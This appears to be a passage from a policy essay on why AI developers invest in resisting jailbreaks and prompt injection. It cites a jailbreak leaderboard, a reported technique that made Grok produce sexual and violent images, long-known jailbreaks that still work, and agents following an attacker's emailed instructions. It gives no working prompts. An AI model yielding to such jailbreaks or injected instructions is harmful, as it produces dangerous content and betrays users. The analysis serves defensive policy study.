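Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment, responded to FAR.AI's leaderboard by saying that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks vary in severity, and that the company was constantly improving its safeguards. His objection has some merit, since FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate, but it doesn't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 withstood the same attacks.

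SpaceXAI has been quieter. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a technique that the security company Mindgard found for making Grok produce sexual and violent images. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard recorded it working that weekend and said that persistent attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI may still have been fixing the flaw without announcing it.

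Other jailbreaks have kept working for months after becoming known. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found leading chatbots still vulnerable to long-known techniques.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while SpaceXAI, listed as xAI, fell from fourth to seventh. Jailbreaks make up only a small part of the index's grades, so neither move shows that a company's safeguards became easier or harder to break.

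### Whom the developers are trying to satisfy

If robustness itself improved a developer's reputation among customers, developers would advertise a top ranking and hurry to correct a bad one. But Anthropic left its ranking out of its next launch post, Google disputed what its result meant, and SpaceXAI kept quiet. The timing is also evidence against a large effect, because FAR.AI attributes the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, so the work began long before its leaderboard existed. Rankings could still influence later spending, and the two published in December are too recent to have had any visible effect.

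Another possibility is that developers gain from looking adequately safe, whether or not they are. They choose which tests to mention and often describe them in terms that nobody can compare. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because OpenAI engaged with a variety of outside testers, which a company can do without performing well in their tests. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing.

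Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests and put up with two months of ridicule. A company that wanted only to look safe could have found an easier way. Anthropic may have acted from conviction, from fear of the harm a misused model could do, or because it expected the government to object to weaker safeguards.

The evidence suggests that governments are the main audience for robustness against misuse. Anthropic made its fastest repair after a government order, and OpenAI worked before launch to block jailbreaks that a government institute had supplied. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards are what allow it to offer Fable to all users. If so, customers pay for robustness whether or not they value it, because they could not buy the model without it.

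Officials have not applied the pressure evenly, which weakens this explanation. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to have stayed on sale after FAR.AI broke them cheaply. The explanation also fits prompt injection less well, since customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that follows an attacker's instructions in an email. A large customer could ask for test results in a private contract negotiation, and outsiders would not see it.

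### Would the safety work have happened anyway?

Some funders of AI safety research worry that outsiders often do work that companies would soon have paid for anyway. Suppose a developer finds it profitable to have $50m worth of testing and repair. If a nonprofit or a government supplies $10m of it free, the developer can cut its own spending to $40m, leaving the model no safer. The free work adds to the total only if it exceeds what the developer wanted or is of a kind the developer would never have bought.

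They also think outsiders who quietly help a company avoid small failures may do harm by delaying rules that would prevent a larger failure. Visible failures make governments and the public more aware of the risks, which creates pressure for regulation.

The argument applies most directly to private red-teaming, where the developer gets a list of flaws and the public learns little. It is weaker where outside testers have skills that the developer can't easily buy. OpenAI ran its own large search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the AI Security Institute still found others that OpenAI had to fix. Public comparisons can change how much testing is profitable. If a published result puts business at risk or leads a regulator to act, the developer in the example may decide that it needs $80m of work instead of $50m. A leaderboard can also warn the public about a weakness before an attacker uses it.
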